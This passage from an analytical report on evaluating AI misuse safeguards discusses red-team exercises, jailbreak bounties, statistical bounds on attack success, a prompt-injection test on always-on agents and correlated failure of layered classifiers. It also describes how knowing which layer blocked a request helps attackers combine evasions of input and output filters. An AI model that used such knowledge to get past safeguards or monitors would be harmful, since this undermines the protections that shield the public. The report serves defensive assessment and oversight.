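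Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure the repair process before release. Their hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it to get every answer in the test before the next update, whereas a real novice could use only a few answers a day because the rest of the work takes time. The test therefore triggers an update after 24 hours or three successful requests, whichever comes first.

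If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer will learn little about its repairs because it will have few to measure. To get more repairs from the same number of discoveries, it can edit each jailbreak into several variants and give each variant to a different red-teamer. Clymer and colleagues also recommend drills in which staff practise responding to a new risk. System cards could usefully include the time from first report to working repair.

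### Keeping risk below the limit after release

The AI Security Institute contributed to Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes three policies for keeping a deployed model's estimated risk under a set limit:

1. The developer evaluates the model's capabilities and safeguards before release, and deploys it only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
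2. It keeps testing the safeguards while the model is in use. Red-teamers can spend months looking for weaknesses and can use whatever attacks become available to real users.
3. If a test predicts that risk will pass the limit, the developer has one month to prevent this by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

Each time the developer updates its risk estimate, it forecasts how high the risk could get over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. If that forecast is below the limit, and the developer can reliably fix the problem within a month, the risk should never pass the limit. The argument requires honest forecasts and a developer willing to withdraw a profitable product when no repair is ready.

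Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily. It might be fast enough to stop a novice who needs several months to make a weapon, and their example simulation supports this under its own assumptions. But they warn that it would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

Astra's cyber abilities are close to that case, since it built its attack on a hardened browser in little more than a day. An attacker would still need to find and reach victims, but a developer that took a month to close a universal cyber jailbreak would probably be too late. For this threat, the developer needs to be able to restrict access within hours, even before it has a fix. If it can't, the case for release must depend much more on preventing the jailbreak.

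### Reopening an assessment

Some changes can invalidate an assessment even if no safeguard has visibly failed. A developer should list these changes before release, along with the tests each would require.

| Change | Why earlier results may no longer apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may have new abilities, and classifiers tuned to the old model may not work | Capabilities, refusals and classifiers |
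| New tools or products | The model can act in ways that the first tests did not include | Threat scenarios, and whether monitors can see and stop the new actions |
| New attack | It may work on many requests or on other models | The attack, its variations and older jailbreaks |
| Wider access | There are more people to vet and more accounts to steal | Identity checks, account security and review speed |

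Astra went through several such changes within weeks of its release. On 22 September, OpenAI added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna to its system card. A week later it added dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously gives an attacker more opportunities and makes delays in monitoring more harmful, so results from short conversations may not apply to it.

Wider access is easy to overlook because the model doesn't change. If OpenAI extends Astra's reduced refusals from Daybreak Red to Daybreak Blue, individuals who can't currently apply for Red will be able to request that access. OpenAI should first test whether its checks on individuals are strong enough for it.

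OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessment to continue after deployment and to draw on monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. It states that assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, which leaves the company free to decide when to do it. A stronger commitment would name the events that require a new assessment and specify whether access stays open during testing.

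## Attacking the complete system

A developer asks red-teamers to attack the assembled system and try to bring about the harm in the threat model. This tests whether someone could get past all of the refusals, filters and account checks in a single campaign, which the developer may not learn from testing each one separately.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expects every attack to fail. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Anthropic expected Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-team experts. Testers can check Anthropic's target because it specifies the type of attacker and the length of the attack, whereas "considerable time and effort" could describe almost any result.

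### Designing the exercise

Red-teamers should attack the version that the public will get, but only some of Fable 5's did. The AI Security Institute had the launch version of the cyber safeguards, while participants in the public bug bounty and most of the outside firms attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar protections. The bounty used Fable 5's classifier, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8 because a probe reads one model's activations. A failed attack on Opus 4.8 is therefore good evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence about Fable 5's probe.

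Readers also need to know how much the tested version blocks, since a system that blocked everything would pass any red-team test. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

The test tasks have to be within the model's ability, or testers can't tell whether the safeguards blocked a task or the model was unable to do it. Anthropic wrote a set of offensive cyber tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If the more capable Fable 5 failed one, the safeguards were the likely reason. But these tasks are easier than the ones Fable 5 would need to complete to be dangerous, so a jailbreak that works on them may not unlock the model's most dangerous abilities.

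Testers should have at least as much skill, time, money and computing power as the attackers in the threat model. How a developer pays them also matters, because people lose interest in a prize that nobody wins. After no one succeeded in Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5, the company switched to hourly pay to keep participants engaged.

Feedback can make an attack much faster. Participants in the Fable 5 bounties couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them, and they had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks. Anthropic's automated red-teamer, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, could undo its last steps or start again, and could run for up to 400 turns. Real attackers with API access can also restart and automate their work, so in this respect attacking was harder for bounty participants than it would be for them.

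The developer should define success before the red-team exercise starts. Success could mean getting one prohibited answer, completing one harmful task or finding a method that works on most tasks. Getting one answer is much easier than finding such a method, so reporting that the red team succeeded or failed means little without the definition.

The exercise should also include a plan for retesting repairs. Besides running regression tests, the developer should give the repaired system back to the people who broke it and record how long they take to break it again. For example, Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, found an attack on an earlier version of the Fable safeguards, and adapting it to the launch version took five days.

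### Why testers see more than attackers

OpenAI let its own red-teamers read Astra's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, which outside users can't see. Four outside firms had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, meaning they could see part of how the system worked. Their testing API showed which safeguard stage had blocked a request.

Developers tell testers the safeguards' rules and let them see why an attack failed, mainly because testers have little time. A red team may have a few weeks before release, while attackers have as long as the model stays available, and there are far more of them. A tester who can see why an attack failed can find in days a weakness that might take outsiders months. The developer also learns which layer to repair. If the safeguards hold against people who know the rules, they probably don't depend on keeping those rules secret.

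Because the testers can see more than a real attacker could, a failed attack is stronger evidence that the safeguards work, but a successful one may be something an outsider would struggle to repeat. The time testers take to succeed is also hard to interpret. If an insider finds a jailbreak in 10 hours, an outsider might need 20 hours or 500, and OpenAI gives no estimate of the difference. A developer that wants to know how much effort a real attacker would need should run a second team with ordinary access.

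### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, safeguards that stop 99% of them have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Safeguards that stop 99.9% have about the same chance of failing at least once in 1,000. To keep the chance of any failure in 100,000 attempts below 10%, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.9999% of them.

Red teams often report no successes, but this doesn't mean the chance of success is zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

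| Attempts without a success | Upper bound on success per attempt | Highest chance for an attacker who makes 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

A short exercise can prove little. If testers fail 100 times, an attacker who makes another 100 attempts could still have a 95% chance of success (first row). The private bounty for Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions without a success, so the upper bound on the success rate is 0.15% per submission. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 78% chance of success within 1,000 attempts.

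These bounds rely on statistical assumptions that don't hold against adaptive attackers. The formula treats each attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success, but attackers learn from failures and can build on partial successes. In the AI Security Institute's work on Fable 5, for example, red-teamers could get answers to single requests within a few hours, and they spent about two more days extending the same approach to longer tasks. Their early failures on the longer tasks would have poorly predicted what they could do two days later.

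People also differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a public red-teaming contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, each a single message to a model. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. If everyone had the same 2.8% chance with each message, half the participants would have succeeded within 25 messages. Some of those who never succeeded probably gave up early, and some of the 26 models were much harder to break than others, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap.

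The number of attempts to break a system can matter less than the number of people trying who are capable of succeeding. Suppose one person in 500 could find a universal jailbreak. A bounty with 200 participants would have about a 67% chance of including no such person, however many attempts they made. After release, about ten of the first 5,000 people to try would be able to find one, and one of them might publish it.

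The bound can also depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents, against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads to turn it against its user. Across 100 runs, an automated attacker sent dots 16,600 malicious emails among many harmless ones, and none succeeded. The bound is about 0.02% if each email counts as an independent attempt and 3% if each run does. The second figure is safer, since emails in the same run share a context and all of them came from the same attacker. But neither figure applies to other attackers. OpenAI's human red-teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information, and OpenAI was still working on known vulnerabilities when it launched the product. It judged the launch appropriate because the attacks needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce.

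### Rating a jailbreak's severity

How severe a jailbreak is depends on how many prohibited requests it gets the model to answer and how much of its ability the model keeps. Some attacks get past the safeguards but impair the model too much for it to be of much use. For example, two attacks on Claude Opus 4 lowered its science scores.

For Astra, OpenAI first measured how much content prohibited by its policies a jailbreak made available. If the jailbreak made more available, OpenAI then measured how much ability the model lost. For cyber jailbreaks, it screened them with a small part of ExploitBench and then ran the full benchmark. Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench without safeguards, so a lower score under a jailbreak would show how much the attack or the remaining safeguards reduced the model's ability.

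The jailbreak that works on the most prohibited requests may not be the one that best preserves the model's ability. Suppose one jailbreak works on 90% of prohibited requests but leaves the model able to do only a fifth of its usual work, while another works on 10% and leaves its ability intact. The first is closer to universal, but a skilled group with a single target might prefer the second if what it needs falls within that 10%.

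Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published in July 2026, also takes account of how quickly a jailbreak could lead to real attacks. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak separately for gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery.

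The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, for example, or when no repair is likely soon. The rule prevents a developer from escaping an unwelcome rating by arguing for a lower level, although the developer still chooses the original scores.

A jailbreak rates level 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, however easy or general the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now rate 0 because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

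The score for ease of discovery makes the severity rating depend on who knows about the jailbreak. The score is zero for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and at its maximum for a public one, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating without any change to the model. This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but less so for measuring how strong the safeguards are, because publishing a weakness doesn't change its size.

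Anthropic and its partners want to turn the draft into a shared standard, similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws. In Anthropic's view, developers have no agreed way to decide which findings are most urgent, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to act. A common scale would help, but some participants have a stake in the ratings. Anthropic would be rating jailbreaks of its own model, and Amazon, one of the partners, reported the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension. The ratings would be more credible if an outside body could assign them or hear appeals.

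### GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5

The AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after about six hours of work, though few attackers have the institute's experience. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration problem.

Fable 5 went through a wider range of exercises, and Anthropic reports the effort behind most of them.

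| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single cyber requests, then some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
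| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal one | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short cyber tasks completed |

The automated red-teamer completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its default safeguards. This is the clearest evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are stronger than those of earlier Claude models, because the attacker and tasks stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and dual-use. The two successful attacks in the public bounty were also on simpler, more dual-use tasks.

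The public bounty's 1,000 hours of testing provide only limited reassurance. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about one every 333 hours. One person working full-time would put in 333 hours in about eight weeks, and a team of eight would do so in about one. The bounty's 100,000 attempts averaged one every 36 seconds, so many were probably small variations on each other.

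Two tests of the launch version of Fable 5 produced results that seem to conflict. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of its harmful single requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences. The AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single offensive cyber requests, probably because it developed its own attack. A test with public jailbreaks shows whether the developer has kept up with attacks already in circulation, but a model that blocks all of them can still have a weakness that an expert could find within hours.

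It is unclear whether Fable 5 met Anthropic's target of withstanding several days of attack. After a little over two days, the institute could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to complete one. The institute's red-teamers thought that changes to their attack might make it work on complete tasks. Anthropic released the model while the institute was still working, and so without the final result of what was probably its most demanding test.

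The institute spent two days on Fable 5 and six hours on GPT-5.5, but it warned that the time taken was not a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing period, and some of the two days went into building the test.

In a smaller exercise, the firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to risky keywords and, once enough pieces had appeared, to the overall pattern of an operation. In another, the firm ALICE couldn't complete any of the tasks but found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

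### The disputes after Fable 5's launch

Soon after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The outlet points out that persuading a model to drop a refusal is different from defeating the separate classifier behind it. Both claims could be true if the material got past the model's refusals but was not what the classifiers were meant to block.

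When Daily Security Review published *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, nobody had independently verified the claim or Anthropic's denial, and the full technical record was not public, so outsiders could not settle the dispute. Publishing a dangerous jailbreak would be irresponsible, but both sides could have shown the evidence to a trusted third party, which could then have announced a severity rating.

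The dispute over Amazon's report was more about severity than facts. Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were supposed to block. It divides jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks reach only the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin, while narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding, and every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June, as minor, and said that nobody had yet found a universal one.

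Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports this view. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The classification still depends on Anthropic's own account of which blocked requests belong to the safety margin. If a red team had defined success as getting anything the system was set to block, it would have counted Amazon's finding as a success.

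What counts as a jailbreak can also change between versions. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, allows some vulnerability discovery that Fable 5 was set to block. Some of what Amazon's researchers obtained through a bypass might now be available to anyone who asks. The number of jailbreaks could therefore fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 even if the safeguards were no better at resisting attack.

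### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested Astra's cyber and biological safeguards by replaying old jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of established ones and running automated searches for new kinds. The old cyber jailbreaks and the variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, but the automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations for these jailbreaks and continues to test the mitigations against new and adapted attacks.

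It is a good sign about the search that OpenAI's red team found jailbreaks, since a team that finds nothing may simply be weak. Outsiders could learn more about the safeguards if OpenAI had published how many jailbreaks the team found, how long each took and whether any was universal. The timing would be especially useful, because if the team found most of them early and then went weeks without another, the remaining ones are probably harder to find, but if it was still finding them at the same rate on the last day, there are probably more.

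OpenAI estimates that one measured part of the automated work used 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, a unit that converts work on different chips into hours on Nvidia's A100. That equals a little over eight days on 1,000 A100s. The estimate includes only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models that generated the attacks, so the full effort was larger.

The GPU-hour total shows that OpenAI took the exercise seriously, but it is a poor measure of how well the safeguards held. A large model that reasons for a long time uses more GPU-hours per attack than a small one, so the total can rise without any additional attacks. A better attacker can also achieve more with less compute, as OpenAI says of GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model. If the next system card reports only 100,000 GPU-hours, readers won't be able to tell whether the testing was weaker or more efficient.

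The four outside firms combined human experts with automated methods. They had worked on earlier OpenAI models and knew the company's policies and safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. They may have found lesser ones that gave access to too little prohibited material or damaged the model's abilities too much to qualify.

OpenAI doesn't name the firms or report how many hours they worked, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their failure. If a serious jailbreak existed and each firm independently had a 50% chance of finding it, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. With a 20% chance each, that figure would rise to about 41%. Firms that used similar methods would be more likely to miss the same weakness, so their combined failure would be even less informative.

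OpenAI's own team found jailbreaks, but the outside firms found none that met the severity criteria. This may be because the internal team could see Astra's reasoning. It's also possible that the firms tested a version OpenAI had already fixed, or that the internal team's jailbreaks didn't meet the criteria either. OpenAI's account doesn't include enough information to tell which of these explanations is right.

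The account of Astra's jailbreak testing also includes no attempt by the AI Security Institute, which had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards a few months earlier. The institute examined Astra before release, but for abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. Repeating the GPT-5.5 exercise with the same team and similar tasks would have given the most direct evidence of how much OpenAI's safeguards had improved.

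### Comparing safeguards across models

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) provides the best long-term comparison, because one organisation ran all the tests. It found that the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, so a system can become much harder to jailbreak and still be breakable by experts.

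The 40-fold difference applies only to some categories of request, and the institute found that safeguards vary in effectiveness between models, so it doesn't follow that models in general became 40 times harder to break in six months. The institute also didn't design the report to rank models or developers.

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compares safeguards by the cost of breaking them. Cost is a useful measure because an assessor can compare it with the attacker's budget in the threat model. But the cheapest known attack is only an upper limit on the true cost, since someone may find a cheaper one. A cost-based ranking should also report the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of using it, because the two differ greatly. For example, one attack that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already been published for an earlier model, so later users spent almost nothing to find it.

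Gray Swan tracks how often jailbreaks succeed in getting help with chemical or biological weapons from 54 models, including some released in November 2026. The last column below extends the biological weapons result to 50 attempts, generously assuming that the attempts are independent.

| Model | Chemical: success in one attempt | Biological: success in one attempt | Biological: at least one success in 50 |
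|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

A single biological jailbreak attempt is about twice as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. Over 50 attempts, both models are more likely than not to fail, so the difference matters much less to a persistent attacker. The difference matters more if the developer bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, because the attacker may never get to make 50 attempts.

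Success rates varied more widely in Gray Swan's November contest, from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't comparable with the benchmark results because the contest had different attackers and counted each message as an attempt. Even a 0.3% rate gives an attacker about a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 independent messages.

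## When several layers protect better than one

Attacks on the complete system show whether the safeguards work in combination, but not how much each layer contributes. Developers often have a separate test result for each layer. They can multiply the miss rates to estimate how many attacks get past every layer, but this assumes the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, three layers that miss 10%, 5% and 20% of attacks would together let through only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001), as few as one excellent layer.

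The multiplication is wrong if attacks that pass one layer are also harder for the others. Let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the events that an attack gets past the first, second and third layers. The chance that it gets past all three is

P(F₁ and F₂ and F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂)

P(F₂ | F₁) is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that got past the first. If the first layer misses 10% of attacks, the second misses 50% of those, and the third misses 60% of the attacks that got past both, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% get through. This is thirty times the 0.1% that would get through if each layer missed 10% of attacks independently.

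Separate tests can't distinguish the two cases, because each layer's overall miss rate can be the same in both. In the second case, the first layer also misses every attack that the second layer misses, so it stops no attacks beyond those the second layer already stops. From the three scores alone, an assessor can conclude only that between 0% and 5% of attacks get through, since the system can't fail more often than its best layer.

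*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the system fails 10% of the time, and a single layer with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer.

The calculation also applies only to layers that can each stop an attack alone. A two-stage filter counts as one layer, with the combined recall of both stages, because an attack gets through if either stage misses it.

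### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Layers built separately don't necessarily fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a voting mechanism compares the outputs, on the assumption that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that Knight and Leveson's 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

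Several layers can let through more attacks than multiplying their miss rates would predict, partly because some attacks are hard for every layer to catch. Suppose one attack in ten is skilled, and two filters each miss 41% of skilled attacks and 1% of ordinary ones, failing independently within each type. Each filter misses 5% of attacks overall, so multiplying gives an estimate of 0.25% getting past both. But about 17% of skilled attacks (41% × 41%) get past both filters. That is 1.7% of all attacks, almost seven times the estimate.

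Ghanem expresses this as a covariance. If m₁ and m₂ are the two filters' chances of missing a given attack, then

P(both miss) = average(m₁) × average(m₂) + covariance(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one filter to catch tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 1.44 percentage points, much more than the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two filters' miss rates. The result also depends on who is attacking. A group that used only skilled attacks would get about 17% of them through, even though each filter blocked 95% of attacks in the mixed test.

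### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have long dealt with common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several layers at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause into a root cause, which is the underlying fault, and a coupling factor, such as shared software, staff or procedures, which exposes several components to that fault.

A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes how the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998. Two types of drive protect a plant against a fault in one of them, but not against a fault in a part that both pumps contain.

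The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is a simple way to allow for such failures. Suppose two layers each miss a share *p* of attacks, and a share *b* of each layer's failures has a common cause. Engineers usually write *b* as the Greek letter beta. The chance that both layers fail is approximately

*bp* + (1 − *b*)²*p*²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers attacks that happen to beat both layers separately. With *p* = 5% and *b* = 10%, the terms are 0.5% and 0.2%, so about 0.7% of attacks get through, compared with 0.25% if the layers failed independently. For three layers, the second term becomes (1 − *b*)³*p*³.

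| Share of failures in common (*b*) | Two layers, each missing 5% | Three layers, each missing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

If the layers have 10% of their failures in common, adding a third layer lowers the system's failure rate only from 0.70% to 0.51%, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5%. Keeping two layers but halving the common share to 5% would lower the rate to 0.48%, so the developer would gain slightly more by making the existing layers less alike than by adding another similar one.

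The beta-factor model exaggerates this limit if a common weakness affects only some of the layers. Two classifiers may share a fault that has no effect on an identity check, but in the model every common failure defeats all the layers. The NRC considers the model useful when data are scarce, but for its own plant models it uses a more detailed method that separately estimates how often exactly two components fail together, exactly three, and so on. That method requires records of past failures, and AI developers publish little suitable data.

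Engineers can estimate *b* from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. Rausand and Lundteigen describe an international safety standard whose 37-question checklist gives values of 0.5% to 5% for control logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. They report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores unexplained.

These values are probably too low for AI safeguards, because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses that layers share, whereas equipment faults are accidental. The two filters above together missed 1.7% of attacks, which corresponds to a *b* of about 31% in this model. An assessor without measurements could calculate the result for several values of *b* and check whether the case for release still holds at the worst plausible value.

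### Weaknesses that AI safeguards share

Safeguards can share a weakness because of how developers build them, how they define harm or what they reveal to an attacker.

| What the layers share | How they could fail together | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A request that the base model misunderstands may mislead both the assistant and a classifier built from the same model | Compare its misses with those of a classifier built from another model |
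| Training data | A topic missing from the common examples is unfamiliar to every layer | Use attacks from people whose work trained none of the layers |
| Policy definitions | Every layer allows something dangerous because the policy classes it as harmless | Ask outside experts to review the policy |
| Staff's blind spots | Nobody builds a defence against a route that nobody considered | Let testers write their own threat scenarios |
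| Feedback to users | An attacker learns which layer responded and concentrates on it | Compare red teams with and without this information |

Buying a classifier from another company only partly solves the first two problems. Ghanem points out that different companies often train their models on overlapping public data, and he cites research finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, two classifiers that fail fairly independently today may not do so after both companies upgrade them.

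Policy errors are harder to find by testing, because testers usually score the safeguards against the same policy. If the policy wrongly permits a dangerous kind of help, the model gives that help, the classifier allows it and the grader marks the answer as safe, so every component test could show a perfect score.

Feedback about which layer blocked a request can help an attacker get past several layers, even if those layers have no technical connection. OpenAI says that showing its outside testers which stage had blocked a request let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. A real attacker would benefit from the same information. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks on Anthropic's older filters that could combine one method of evading the input classifier with another for evading the output classifier. An attacker who knew which classifier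 had responded could develop each method more easily.

Human reviewers can also repeat a classifier's mistakes. Ghanem notes that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own view no longer judge independently of it. A developer could test for this by giving reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations and showing them the classifier's verdict on only some of each.

### Making layers fail differently

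OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards to "decorrelate" them. This should help, because an error in one set of training examples doesn't automatically carry over to the other. But the layers could still share a policy, a list of threats or a base model. OpenAI doesn't report how often the layers fail on the same requests, so outsiders can't tell how much the separate training helps.

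Layers can also use different signals. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, with two external classifiers, which read the conversation. They ranked jailbreak attempts by each system's score and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The two classifiers' rankings agreed more closely with each other than the probe's ranking did with the small classifier's.

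Combining the probe with the small external classifier stopped more attacks and used less compute than combining the two external classifiers. All three systems were trained on the same kind of data, but the two external classifiers had different base models. Changing the signal therefore seems to have mattered more here than changing the base model.

The comparison is good evidence that the probe adds something, but it doesn't give the conditional miss rates needed for the calculation above. Two systems can rank most attempts differently and still miss the same few dangerous ones. The researchers also chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, so the combinations may perform slightly worse on new attacks.

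Sometimes one better layer is safer than two that miss the same attacks. For example, Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. Red-teamers had found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question against the older pair, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

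Besides having fewer layers, the new classifier used a larger model to check answers. Still, an assessor who only counted layers would have preferred the older system.

Two layers can even stop more attacks than independent ones would, if the second is especially good at catching what the first misses. Suppose the first misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 5% overall, but only 2% of those that got past the first. Then 0.2% get through both, compared with 0.5% if the layers were independent. A developer could aim for this by training a filter on attacks that beat the model's refusals, though it would need to test the filter on attacks from other people.

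### Testing layers on the same attacks

An ablation test runs the same attacks on the complete system and on the system with one layer switched off. The table uses the three layers from the start of the section. In the correlated case, the third layer is assumed to miss 60% of the attacks that get past the first, whether or not the second would have stopped them.

| Layers running | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through if failures are correlated |
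|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 3% |
| First layer off | 1% | 3% |
| Second layer off | 2% | 6% |
| Third layer off | 0.5% | 5% |

If the first layer blocks 90% of attacks and the layers are independent, switching it off lets through ten times as many. Switching it off changes nothing if the layers are correlated so that the others block every attack it would have blocked. The developer would probably learn more from this test than from the first layer's 90% score.

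A layer may be worth keeping even if switching it off alone makes no difference in this test. If two layers do nearly the same job, switching off either one changes little, but switching off both could leave a large gap. Testers should remove layers in pairs as well as one at a time. They should also let red-teamers adapt their attacks to each version, because replaying old attacks shows only how the system handles those attacks.

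Evaluators can also test each later layer only on attacks that got past the earlier ones, which directly measures its conditional miss rate. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio for pairs of AI systems that write and check software. For safeguards, this would be a layer's miss rate on attacks that beat the previous layer, divided by its miss rate on attacks chosen independently of the previous layer. A ratio of 1 suggests independence, and a higher ratio suggests correlated failure. In the opening example, the second layer's ratio is 50% ÷ 5% = 10.

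OpenAI's published tests of refusals and of the misuse filter don't measure how often both fail on the same request. GPT-5.6 Sol mishandled 5.7% of severe biology requests, and the biology filter for GPT-5.6 missed 5.2% of its own test set. If these failures were independent, about 0.3% of severe requests would get past both layers. If the filter missed half of the requests that Sol mishandled, the figure would be nearly 3%. Even the 0.3% is doubtful, because the two rates come from different sets of requests.

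Strong early layers make the conditional test harder, because few attacks get through to the later layers. Astra handled 99.8% of severe biology requests safely, so only about two of every 1,000 such requests would be left for the filter. Testers would need about 50,000 requests to get 100 that test the filter.

Successful jailbreaks are a more efficient source of test cases. On OpenAI's fixed set, Sol without its outer safeguards gave unsafe help on about nine in ten severe biology prompts. Running the filter on those exchanges would show how well it catches what Sol fails to refuse. OpenAI doesn't report doing this. Red-teamers facing both layers would still need to confirm the result, since people who have to beat a filter will write different attacks.

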